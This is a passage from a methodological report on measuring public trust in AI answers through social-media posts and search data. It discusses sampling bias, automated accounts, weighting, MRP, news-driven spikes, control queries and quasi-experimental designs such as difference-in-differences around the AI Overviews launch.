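| People recorded | Usual margin of error (points) | Actual error if ρ stays at 0.005 (points) | Actual error if trusting people stay 38% more likely to post (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 2.6 million | 0.06 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 26 million | 0.02 | 0.75 | 7.9 |

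The last column is probably closer to what happens when a team buys more posts from the same platform. The team collects more people of both kinds in the same proportions, so the published margin of error shrinks while the actual error stays the same. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox".

Researchers cannot calculate ρ, the correlation between appearing in the data and holding the view being measured, from posts alone, because the posts include only people who posted. They need an outside figure for the whole population, such as an election result. Using the 2016 American result, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump in a large survey. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

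### Three surveys of vaccination

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. In April its estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people, and by mid-May it was 17 percentage points too high. A survey by Axios and the polling firm Ipsos had about 1,000 responses per wave but was off by 4.2 points in mid-May, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

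The Facebook survey invited a random sample of the platform's active users, which gave it an advantage over collections of posts. Its bias came from who used Facebook and who accepted the invitation. Ipsos had recruited its panel by mail from a list of home addresses and gave internet access to members who had none.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found the same pattern in India. Two surveys overestimated vaccination between May and September 2021, and the one with a typical sample of 25,000 was further from the official count than the one with 2,700.

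*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) replied to an earlier draft by Bradley and colleagues and defended the Facebook survey, which Reinhart and Tibshirani helped to run. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but argued that it was built to detect changes and compare places, which a biased sample can do if the bias is steady. By early May, its ranking of the states agreed well with official records (rank correlation 0.8). A random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately that summer. They also pointed out that Meng's identity assumes every answer is true, so errors in the answers add to the error it describes. For social-media posts, mislabeled opinions would be one such added error.

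This is a good defense of comparisons between places, but a weaker defense of trends. Reinhart and Tibshirani found a high correlation over time within each state, but the number of people who have ever had a first dose can only rise, so almost any survey's estimate would have risen with it. Bradley and colleagues found that the error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the speed of the increase.

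The survey's error could have grown even if its response bias stayed the same. If vaccinated people were always twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated people, the survey would show 9.5% when the true rate was 5%, and 67% when it was 50%. The error would rise from 4.5 points to 17. Similarly, if people who distrust AI are always twice as likely to post about it as everyone else, a rise in distrust from 10% to 30% will look like a rise from 18% to 46%. An index of posts would show the right direction but exaggerate the change. If willingness to post also changes, as it did on X, even the direction may be wrong.

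### Automated accounts and AI-written posts

Wass and colleagues cite past estimates that 9% to 15% of active X users are automated. That range comes from 2017 research, five years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to the present. Language models have since made it cheap to run accounts that write varied, fluent posts, and software trained to spot the repetitive bots of 2017 may miss them.

The share of accounts that are automated also understates their effect on posts. If 12% of accounts are automated and each posts five times as often as a person, they write 41% of the posts. If 90% of their posts praise AI, perhaps because many advertise AI products, compared with 55% of people's posts, the measured share of posts praising AI will be 69%. Wass and colleagues kept automated accounts in their collection as part of the information environment. That is reasonable for a study of what people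 on X might see, but it makes the figures harder to interpret as public opinion.

Coordinated accounts are a more serious problem because their posts can look like a change in public opinion. DeVerna and colleagues warn of "swarms" of AI agents that make one health claim appear to come from many independent people. A swarm that praised or attacked a chatbot could shift a trust index within hours. Counting each account once would not help, since the operator can create more accounts.

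Researchers should count posts that people wrote with a chatbot's help, since a person who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about a hospital still has that complaint. Removing everything that looks AI-written would also bias a study of trust in AI, because people who trust chatbots are probably more willing to write with them. Suppose that, of 1,000 posts by different people, 600 express trust in AI and 400 express distrust. If 30% of the trusting posts and 10% of the distrustful ones were written with a chatbot, deleting those posts lowers the trusting share from 60% to 54%. Researchers therefore need to identify automated accounts, which is harder than running a detector on the text.

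The EU's AI Act may help a little. DeVerna and colleagues note that it requires companies to mark generative AI output in a form that software can read. Such a mark could show that a chatbot wrote a post, but not whether a person chose to publish it.

### Who can get the data

Companies affect who ends up in a sample by deciding which posts outsiders can collect and at what price. In 2023 X ended free access to its data and introduced paid plans, including one that allowed up to a million posts a month for $5,000. At that price, the 13.1 million posts in the vaccine study by Zhou and colleagues would have cost $70,000 and taken 14 months to collect. A team with less money has to use fewer keywords, shorter periods or a cheaper platform, each of which changes which people it studies.

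Researchers who buy posts through an intermediary also depend on that supplier. Wass and colleagues obtained their posts from Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, and their contract does not let them share the posts. Another team would need its own access to repeat the search, and might get a different set of posts because some had been deleted. A monitoring project would have to watch for changes in what its supplier delivers, since a drop in posts from one country could result from a change in the contract.

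In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, requires an application and is open to fewer people. Facebook has more than three times as many American users as X, so this loss matters for anyone studying ordinary people's reactions to AI.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request nonpublic data to study risks to people in the EU. This data could include how many people saw a post, which would help measure exposure to AI-generated claims. But the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and DeVerna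 and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that compliance had fallen well short of the requirements.

They add that AI has itself made access worse, because companies now value users' posts as training data and guard them more closely.

### Privacy and consent

Neither Wass and colleagues nor Akhter and colleagues sought consent or an ethics review, on the grounds that their data were public. That argument is stronger for Akhter and colleagues, who used a Google Trends index that combines many people's searches and contains no individual records. Wass and colleagues used posts, which have individual authors. They report no names and analyze their data in aggregate, but their article prints example posts, and if the wording is unaltered, a reader may be able to find the author by searching for it. These examples are mostly harmless statements about technology, but a study of misplaced trust would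 look for posts in which people describe their symptoms and medicines. It should paraphrase those posts or ask permission to quote them.

Someone who posts about a rash to forty followers may not expect a health agency to store the post and infer their age and politics from it. Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by keeping only the data they need and deleting names early. But linking a person's posts over time or to survey answers requires some identifier, so the studies that would best measure trust are also the most intrusive, and researchers should ask for consent to do them.

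Asking for consent also changes the sample. People who agree to share their posts or chatbot conversations are probably less worried about privacy than those who refuse, and attitudes to privacy are likely to be related to trust in AI. Respecting deletions removes some of the people who were misled, but a person who deletes an embarrassing post has a good claim to have it removed from the data too. Researchers can publish the number of refusals and deletions without identifying anyone, so that readers at least know how much is missing.

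### Weighting to the census

The standard way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to people from groups it underrepresents. Suppose 80% of the people who post about AI are college graduates, compared with 40% of adults. Among the posters, 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates trust AI, which gives 66% overall. Weighting each group to its share of the adult population lowers the estimate to 58%.

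Weighting assumes that posters in each group have the same opinions as non-posters in that group. If trust in both groups is 15 points lower among all adults than among posters, the true figure is 43%, and weighting has removed only 8 points of a 23-point error. Bradley and colleagues show that large errors can remain after weighting, even with good data. The Facebook survey did not weight on education, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. But the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, did weight on education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May.

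Posts are harder to weight than surveys because few people state their age or education on a profile. Researchers have to guess these from names, photographs and writing style, which introduces errors and further intrudes on privacy. The most useful characteristic to weight by would be whether the person uses AI, since users trust it much more than non-users do. The census has no figure for AI use, so researchers would have to take one from a probability survey.

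### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Weighting becomes unstable when groups are small. If a dataset of posts includes only five rural women over 65 without a degree, their opinions might have to represent those of millions of people. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) deals with this by first using a statistical model to estimate opinion in every combination of age, sex, education and place, drawing on similar groups when one has little data. The researcher then averages the estimates, weighting each by the number of such people in the census.

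In a simplified example, suppose all five women in the group trust AI, but the model predicts 60% based on similar people. If that prediction counts as much as 20 people's answers, the estimate is (5 × 100% + 20 × 60%)/25, or 68%. With 500 women in the group, their own answers would determine nearly all of the estimate.

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) makes better use of sparse data than simple weighting, but like simple weighting, it assumes that people who post resemble people in the same group who don't. It also assumes that the model includes the right characteristics and combines them correctly. If people who have had a bad experience with a chatbot post more than others of the same age, education and place, MRP will overstate distrust in every estimate. It would be better suited to comparing regions with few posts each than to estimating how many people nationally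 trust AI.

### Following the same users

A fixed panel follows the same accounts over time, so people joining or leaving the platform can't create a false trend. A panel of X accounts chosen in 2020 would have included many of the Democrats who later stopped posting, and a researcher would have noticed when they stopped.

Researchers can't tell from a social-media panel what people think of AI after they stop posting about it. If 300 of a panel's 1,000 members post about AI in January and 200 do in December, but only 100 post in both months, those 100 provide the only direct evidence of changed opinions. Treating them as typical means assuming that the others' reasons for not posting had nothing to do with trust in AI. But people who give up on chatbots may stop mentioning them, and the remaining posts would then make the panel look more trusting.

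A panel becomes less representative of a platform's users over time because it leaves out people who joined after it began, so researchers have to add new members regularly and report them separately. The original members also differed from the public, so a panel can improve only the measurement of changes in exposure or trust. It can't correct errors in their starting levels.

### Surveys triggered by a search or a post

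Eysenbach proposed short surveys triggered by a search or a post. These can also include a request for consent, and they reach people who still remember what happened.

This method assumes that people who accept the invitation resemble those who ignore it, and so few accept that the estimate depends almost entirely on this assumption. If 10% respond and 60% of them doubted the answer, the share of everyone invited who doubted it could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, because none or all of the people who did not respond may have doubted it. If 90% responded and the same proportion of them doubted it, the range would be 54% to 64%. Paying people to take part and sending reminders would narrow the range, but an unexpected message from a health agency may alarm someone who has just written about an illness.

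A survey that recruits people through their searches or posts would miss those who accept a wrong answer and never search or post about it, even if everyone invited responded. Inviting a random sample of a platform's users, as the Facebook survey did, would include some of them, but it requires the company's help and still leaves out everyone who isn't on the platform.

### Measuring the difference between posters and everyone else

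Meng suggests learning about ρ from earlier cases in which the truth became known, such as the previous election, and using those values to judge how wrong a new sample might be. For trust in AI, a probability survey could provide the starting point by asking all respondents whether they trust AI answers and whether they have posted publicly about AI in the past year.

A survey may include too few people who post about trust in AI to compare them with everyone else. If one adult in 1,000 does so, a survey of 5,000 people will include about five. Asking instead about any public post on AI might identify 4% of adults, or 200 respondents, enough to estimate the share of them who trust AI to within about 7 points. The researcher could then see whether posters trust AI much more or less than everyone else, and correct the social-media index by the difference. This correction assumes that the difference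 stays the same until the next survey, so a researcher using it on X between 2020 and 2024 would have needed to repeat the survey several times.

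## News coverage, product changes and other causes that move the signals

Search and social-media measures of trust in AI answers can change even when trust doesn't. They may move because a newspaper reports a chatbot's mistake, Google redesigns its results page, or researchers switch to a new model for labeling posts. A monitoring team has to distinguish these effects from changes in trust.

### Searches follow the news

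Ricotta and colleagues compared American news coverage of three drugs promoted as COVID-19 treatments (hydroxychloroquine, ivermectin and remdesivir) with Google searches for them from 2019 to 2022. For each state and day, they took each drug's search index from Google Trends and used Media Cloud, an open archive of news stories, to find the share of articles in the state's news outlets that mentioned the drug.

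Many states had no searches or coverage on most days, so the researchers fitted two models. One estimated the odds that a state had any searches, and the other estimated how much searching rose with coverage on days with searches. Each additional unit of coverage was associated with 21.3% more same-day searching for hydroxychloroquine, 18.3% more for ivermectin and 12.8% more for remdesivir. A unit is the root mean square of the coverage figures, a kind of average that gives most weight to days of heavy coverage. The increases compound, so with five units of hydroxychloroquine coverage, searching would be 1.213⁵, or about 2.6, times as high.

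Ricotta and colleagues also ran the models in reverse to see whether searches predicted coverage. They concluded that these associations were much weaker for all three drugs, but some of their same-day figures don't fit that conclusion.

| Drug | Rise in searches per unit of coverage | Rise in coverage per unit of searches | Odds ratio, any searches given coverage | Odds ratio, any coverage given searches |
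|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 21.3% | 30.4% | 2.37 | 2.29 |
| Ivermectin | 18.3% | About 16% | 2.36 | 1.92 |
| Remdesivir | 12.8% | 8.4% | 1.96 | 1.98 |

For hydroxychloroquine, the reverse percentage is larger. But the percentages don't show which influence was stronger, because coverage is measured as a share of articles and searching as an index that Google scales separately for each state. The same-day odds ratios don't show it either. An odds ratio between two yes-or-no measures is the same in both directions, so any difference between the two odds-ratio columns must come from the models' adjustments.

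The delayed associations are better evidence that news led searches. One day after coverage, the odds ratio for any searches was 3.48 for hydroxychloroquine and 3.06 for remdesivir, both higher than on the same day. When searches came first, the odds ratios for later coverage fell as the delay grew.

Even so, the researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out events that drove both series. "Trump" was by far the most common word to appear with hydroxychloroquine in the news, and the name of the podcaster Joe Rogan was among the fastest-growing searches related to ivermectin. The researchers adjusted for each state's politics, rural population and social vulnerability, but each measure had one fixed value per state, so the adjustment can't account for events on particular days.

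Search volume also doesn't track news coverage. Searches for remdesivir peaked in late April 2020 and soon dropped, although coverage stayed high all year. People may look up an unfamiliar drug once and then know what it is. Some of the people searching weren't patients, since "remdesivir stock" was among the top related searches.

If searches for "is ChatGPT accurate" jump after a newspaper reports a chatbot's mistake, the jump is better evidence of attention than of new doubt. Many of the people searching may never have used a chatbot, and others may already have distrusted it. A second story a month later might draw fewer searches but change more people's opinions of chatbots.

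A monitoring team should track news coverage alongside searches, so that it can compare each spike in searches with the usual response to that much coverage. Cruvinel and colleagues advise researchers to record outside events, including public campaigns and celebrity endorsements, and to check how much extreme values affect their results. Search volume several weeks later, when coverage has faded, may be more informative than the peak, though it could still reflect sources that the news data miss. For example, searches for ivermectin stayed about as high two days after coverage as on the day itself, and Ricotta and colleagues suggest that podcasts and social media may have kept interest going.

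### Questions that leave the public charts

Someone who wonders whether ChatGPT is accurate can now ask an AI system instead of looking for a website. One option is AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search that Google launched in the United States in May 2025. It is hard to find out whether Google Trends counts questions asked there.

Google filters out the searches that AI Mode and AI Overviews run internally, but its Trends FAQ doesn't mention the questions that people type into AI Mode. Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* (2026) uses Trends data on those questions, but notes on its last page that the data are "not publicly available on trends.google.com". The public charts therefore probably leave these questions out. Neither document explains whether they still count toward the total number of searches by which Google divides each term's searches.

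The filter reduces the effect of queries that software generates, but it does not correct for people moving their own questions to AI Mode. *Analyzing and modeling public interest in fishery resources* (Ota and Hayashizaki, 2026), a study of Japanese searches for fish, correctly cited the filter as a reason why AI-generated queries were unlikely to affect its data. Its series ended in 2023, before AI Mode existed, but a series that runs to 2026 is exposed to this shift.

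AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the web-analytics company Similarweb reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). That share is small, but some kinds of search have probably moved to AI Mode much faster than others. Google reports that the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional one, and that the most common first words are "what", "how", "I", "is" and "can". "Is ChatGPT accurate" and "can I trust ChatGPT" are the kind of question people now ask in AI Mode.

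Suppose AI Mode takes 6.8% of all searches but 25% of those that express doubt about AI, and the public charts omit searches made in AI Mode. Charts that used to include 1,000 doubt queries per million searches would now include 750 per 932,000. The share would fall by about 20%, although people have as many doubts as before.

Google's methods can change too. Its FAQ now warns of random noise in the data, but an earlier version did not. Readers can't tell whether Google had started adding the noise or had only started mentioning it. Researchers should save a dated copy of the documentation with every download.

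### When the total number of searches changes

Because Google Trends reports a query's share of all searches, the index can move when only the total has changed. For example, if doubt queries stay at 1,000 while total searches fall from 1,000,000 to 800,000, their share rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, and the index rises from 80 to 100. The table adds two other cases, with all four shares on the same scale.

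| | Doubt queries | All searches | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.100% | 80 |
| Total searches fall | 1,000 | 800,000 | 0.125% | 100 |
| Total searches rise | 1,000 | 1,250,000 | 0.080% | 64 |
| Chatbot users search less | 610 | 883,000 | 0.069% | 55 |

The last row uses a finding from Shi and colleagues' panel of 45,386 American households. Weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when a household took up ChatGPT, but by weeks 20 to 30 they had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average. In the row's hypothetical case, the people who took up ChatGPT had made 30% of all searches and every doubt query, and they cut both by 39%. The index then drops by almost a third because the people with most reason to doubt a chatbot are using Google less.

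Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, so something else in their lives may have reduced their searching. Shi and colleagues therefore studied a change that OpenAI made on February 5, 2025, when it gave people without accounts access to ChatGPT's web search. They compared households that gained access with households that had used Google's Gemini chatbot. Conventional searching showed no detectable change overall. But households that had searched little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of 35.8%, while the estimate for heavier searchers was positive and imprecise. If that pattern has continued, heavy searchers make up a growing share of the activity in Google Trends.

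Google's AI Overviews seem to have had less effect on how often people search. When Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews from a random group for two weeks, the number of searches didn't change. This suggests that the move to chatbots is more likely than the overviews to reduce the total number of searches, although habits may take longer than two weeks to change.

Nobody outside Google can tell which row of the table is most accurate. Google reports that queries are at an all-time high. If the index's denominator includes AI Mode queries, that growth would lower the index for a query with steady volume. If it excludes them, the denominator could be shrinking even while Google's business grows.

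### Feeds, marketing, wording and labels

Social-media companies decide which posts people see. Wass and colleagues note that ranking posts by engagement (likes, replies and shares) can favor emotional ones. Suppose 800 calm posts and 200 angry posts about AI each get 100 views, so angry posts get 20% of views. If the platform changes its ranking and each angry post now gets 400 views, their share rises to 50%. The count of angry posts would not change at first, but a measure of anger weighted by views or reposts would jump. The count may rise later if people learn that angry posts get attention and write more of them.

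Marketing creates a different problem because a company's promotional posts for a new chatbot appear in the same week as the reactions of people trying it. If 600 of 1,000 ordinary posts express trust and the launch adds 250 promotional posts that all do, the trusting share rises from 60% to 68%. A team can check for this by plotting personal accounts separately from companies and professional promoters. Search data are harder to check. Google says it sometimes deliberately leaves suspicious searches in Trends because removing them would alert the people responsible.

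The words people use for AI also change. A keyword list written in 2023 would not include "AI Mode", and someone who used to write "ChatGPT" may now write only "I asked AI". Adding new words keeps the list current but can make the counts jump on the day they are added, so a team should run the old and new lists side by side for a while.

Some names are also ambiguous. Ota and Hayashizaki found that the Japanese word for Pacific saury, written in one script, mostly brought up pages about a person with the same name, so they used another script. Researchers can't do this with "Gemini", which is also a star sign, or "Claude", which is also a first name. Searches for "Gemini" also meant something different before Google gave its chatbot that name, so a series that spans the change can't be treated as one measure.

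Finally, a team may replace the model that labels its posts. In the benchmark by Wass and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.64 and GPT-4 scored 0.79 on whether a post called health AI safe. A switch to the better model would have improved the labels and broken the series. Suppose 60% of posts about trust are trusting in both months. The old model recognizes 90% of the trusting posts and 60% of the distrustful ones, so it reports

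0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 70%

The new model recognizes the same 90% of trusting posts but 85% of the distrustful ones, and reports

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 60%

Trust appears to fall by ten points in the month when the new labeling model replaces the old one. The remedy is to relabel the old posts with the new model, or at least to label several months of posts with both models. Teams that rent a model should do this before the provider withdraws the old version.

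### Control queries and dated events

The easiest way to separate some of these causes is to track a control query, which should respond to everything that affects the doubt queries except doubt about AI. "Is Wikipedia accurate" is a reasonable choice because students also type it for homework, it has the same form, and people might just as well ask it in AI Mode. If total searches fell from 1,000,000 to 800,000 while the number of searches for each query stayed the same, both queries' shares would rise by 25% and the ratio between them would not change. If the share for "is ChatGPT accurate" rose and the control's share didn't, a change in total searches could not be the reason.

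The method assumes that the other causes affect both queries equally, which is doubtful here because people who use ChatGPT are probably quicker than Wikipedia readers to take their questions to a chatbot. Using several controls is safer than using one, and a team should choose them before looking at the results.

An interrupted time series uses the signal's own past as the comparison. The researcher fits a trend to the weeks before a dated event, projects it forward, and measures how far the later weeks depart from it:

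*y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *c* × after + *d* × (weeks since the event) + error

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* the trend before the event, *c* the sudden jump and *d* the change in slope. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. Suppose the index for doubt queries had been rising by one point a week and stood at 50 when a newspaper reported a chatbot's dangerous advice. At that rate, the index would be 58 after eight weeks. If it is 70 instead, the estimated effect at that point is 12 points.

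This assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. AI companies release products so often that an eight-week window will usually contain another event. Rahimzadeh and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit posts before and after model releases have the same problem, as does Rafe and Das's test for a change around the AI milestones of 2022.

Most people learn of a failure only through the news, so adjusting for coverage would also remove much of the failure's effect. A team could learn more by comparing reported failures with unreported ones, such as a rise in wrong answers that audits find after an update. If a chatbot's users grew more doubtful before any journalist noticed the failure, their own experience would be the more likely cause.

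### Staggered launches

Google introduced AI Overviews in different countries at different times, which gives researchers a comparison group. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the May 2024 US launch to study visits to Wikipedia. It compares English articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers live mostly in countries that did not yet have AI Overviews by default. This design is called difference-in-differences, and the average monthly visits per article from search engines show how it works.

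| Edition | December 2023–April 2024 | May–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

AI Overviews do not appear to account for all of the 15.7% drop in visits to the English edition, because the German edition lost 10.8% without them. The English edition kept 84.3% of its visits and the German one kept 89.2%. Dividing 0.843 by 0.892 gives about 0.945, so the estimated effect of AI Overviews is a fall of about 5.5%. The published estimates are 5.45% when the English edition is compared with the German and 4.82% when it is compared with the French, each based on roughly half a million pairs of articles.

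The key assumption is that, without AI Overviews, visits to the two editions would have changed by the same proportion. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested this and found no significant drift between the editions before the launch, and no effect when they pretended that the launch had happened in March. However, the result remains statistically significant only if later departures from the shared trend were no more than about 40% as large as the biggest one before the launch (35% for French). A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5%, three times as large, so the estimated effect depends a good deal on the choice of control.

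Agarwal and Sen object that this kind of design can't rule out other events that affected one group more than the other. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-4o the same week that AI Overviews launched in the United States. If English speakers adopted it faster than German speakers, part of the lost traffic went to ChatGPT.

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) used a different comparison group to measure the effect of AI Overviews on Reddit. Google excludes forums with adult content from AI Overviews, so the study compared 34,329 adult forums with 70,683 others from January 2024 to July 2025. After AI Overviews expanded internationally in August 2024, average daily comments rose from 105 to 115 in the other forums and fell from 32 to 29 in the adult ones. The study assumes that both kinds of forum would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is a strong assumption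 for such different communities.

If the effect is real, it matters for social listening, because several studies of opinion about AI rely on Reddit. AI Overviews often link to Reddit, and new visitors may leave comments. A decision at Google could therefore increase the number of posts about AI on Reddit and change the kind of people who write them.

These studies measured visits and comments. The same design could measure trust if survey teams asked identical questions in several countries before and after a launch. Aral and colleagues found AI answers in Google results in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. France and Turkey were among the exceptions. A team with surveys from both years could compare the change in trust in Germany with the change in France. It would have to assume that trust would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the launch, and that France's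 exclusion had nothing to do with French attitudes to AI. Few countries remain for comparison because so many gained AI answers within a year.

### Random assignment and panels

Random assignment needs weaker assumptions, but it requires a company or a browser extension to control what people see. The *Washington Post* ran such an experiment before it launched an AI search feature. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes the behavior of 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site between October 1 and November 7, 2024. For 10,922 of them, an AI answer citing up to five articles appeared above the ordinary results. The study found that the AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse.

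News could have affected even this study's results. The share of readers assigned to the AI version varied by day, and the presidential election fell on November 5. If the AI group had included more people who arrived in election week, a simple comparison would have mixed the effect of AI answers with the effect of the election. The analysis therefore relies only on the assumption that readers assigned on the same day were comparable, after adjustment for what they had done before searching. The adjusted results were close to the unadjusted ones.

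People in an experiment can also avoid the treatment they were assigned. Agarwal and Sen used an extension to send a third group of 295 people to AI Mode for all their searches. Many of them removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left, so Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory. A survey of only those who stayed would have overstated trust in AI Mode.

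Researchers could use a panel to link exposure to later belief without controlling what people see. Chapekis and colleagues analyzed 2.5 million page visits by 900 people. Researchers could ask a panel like this one, two weeks later, about the claims in the AI answers they saw. But a person who saw an overview about a drug had usually searched for that drug, and may already have held stronger views about it. To estimate the AI answer's effect, researchers would have to assume that people with the same earlier beliefs and interests would have changed their minds equally without it. Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claims from their data, even about clicks.

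The most promising design would add questions about belief to the experiment by Agarwal and Sen. The experiment's browser extension removes overviews after Google has produced them, so it could save the text for both groups. Each participant would later judge a claim from the overview for one of their own searches, even if the extension had removed it, and experts would grade the claims. If the overviews made people more likely to believe wrong claims, the group that saw them would accept more of those claims than the other group.

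With about 770 participants and one wrong claim each, such a study could estimate the difference to within about 7 percentage points. It would probably understate the effect. The extension works only in Chrome on a computer, so people in the group without overviews could still read them on their phones.
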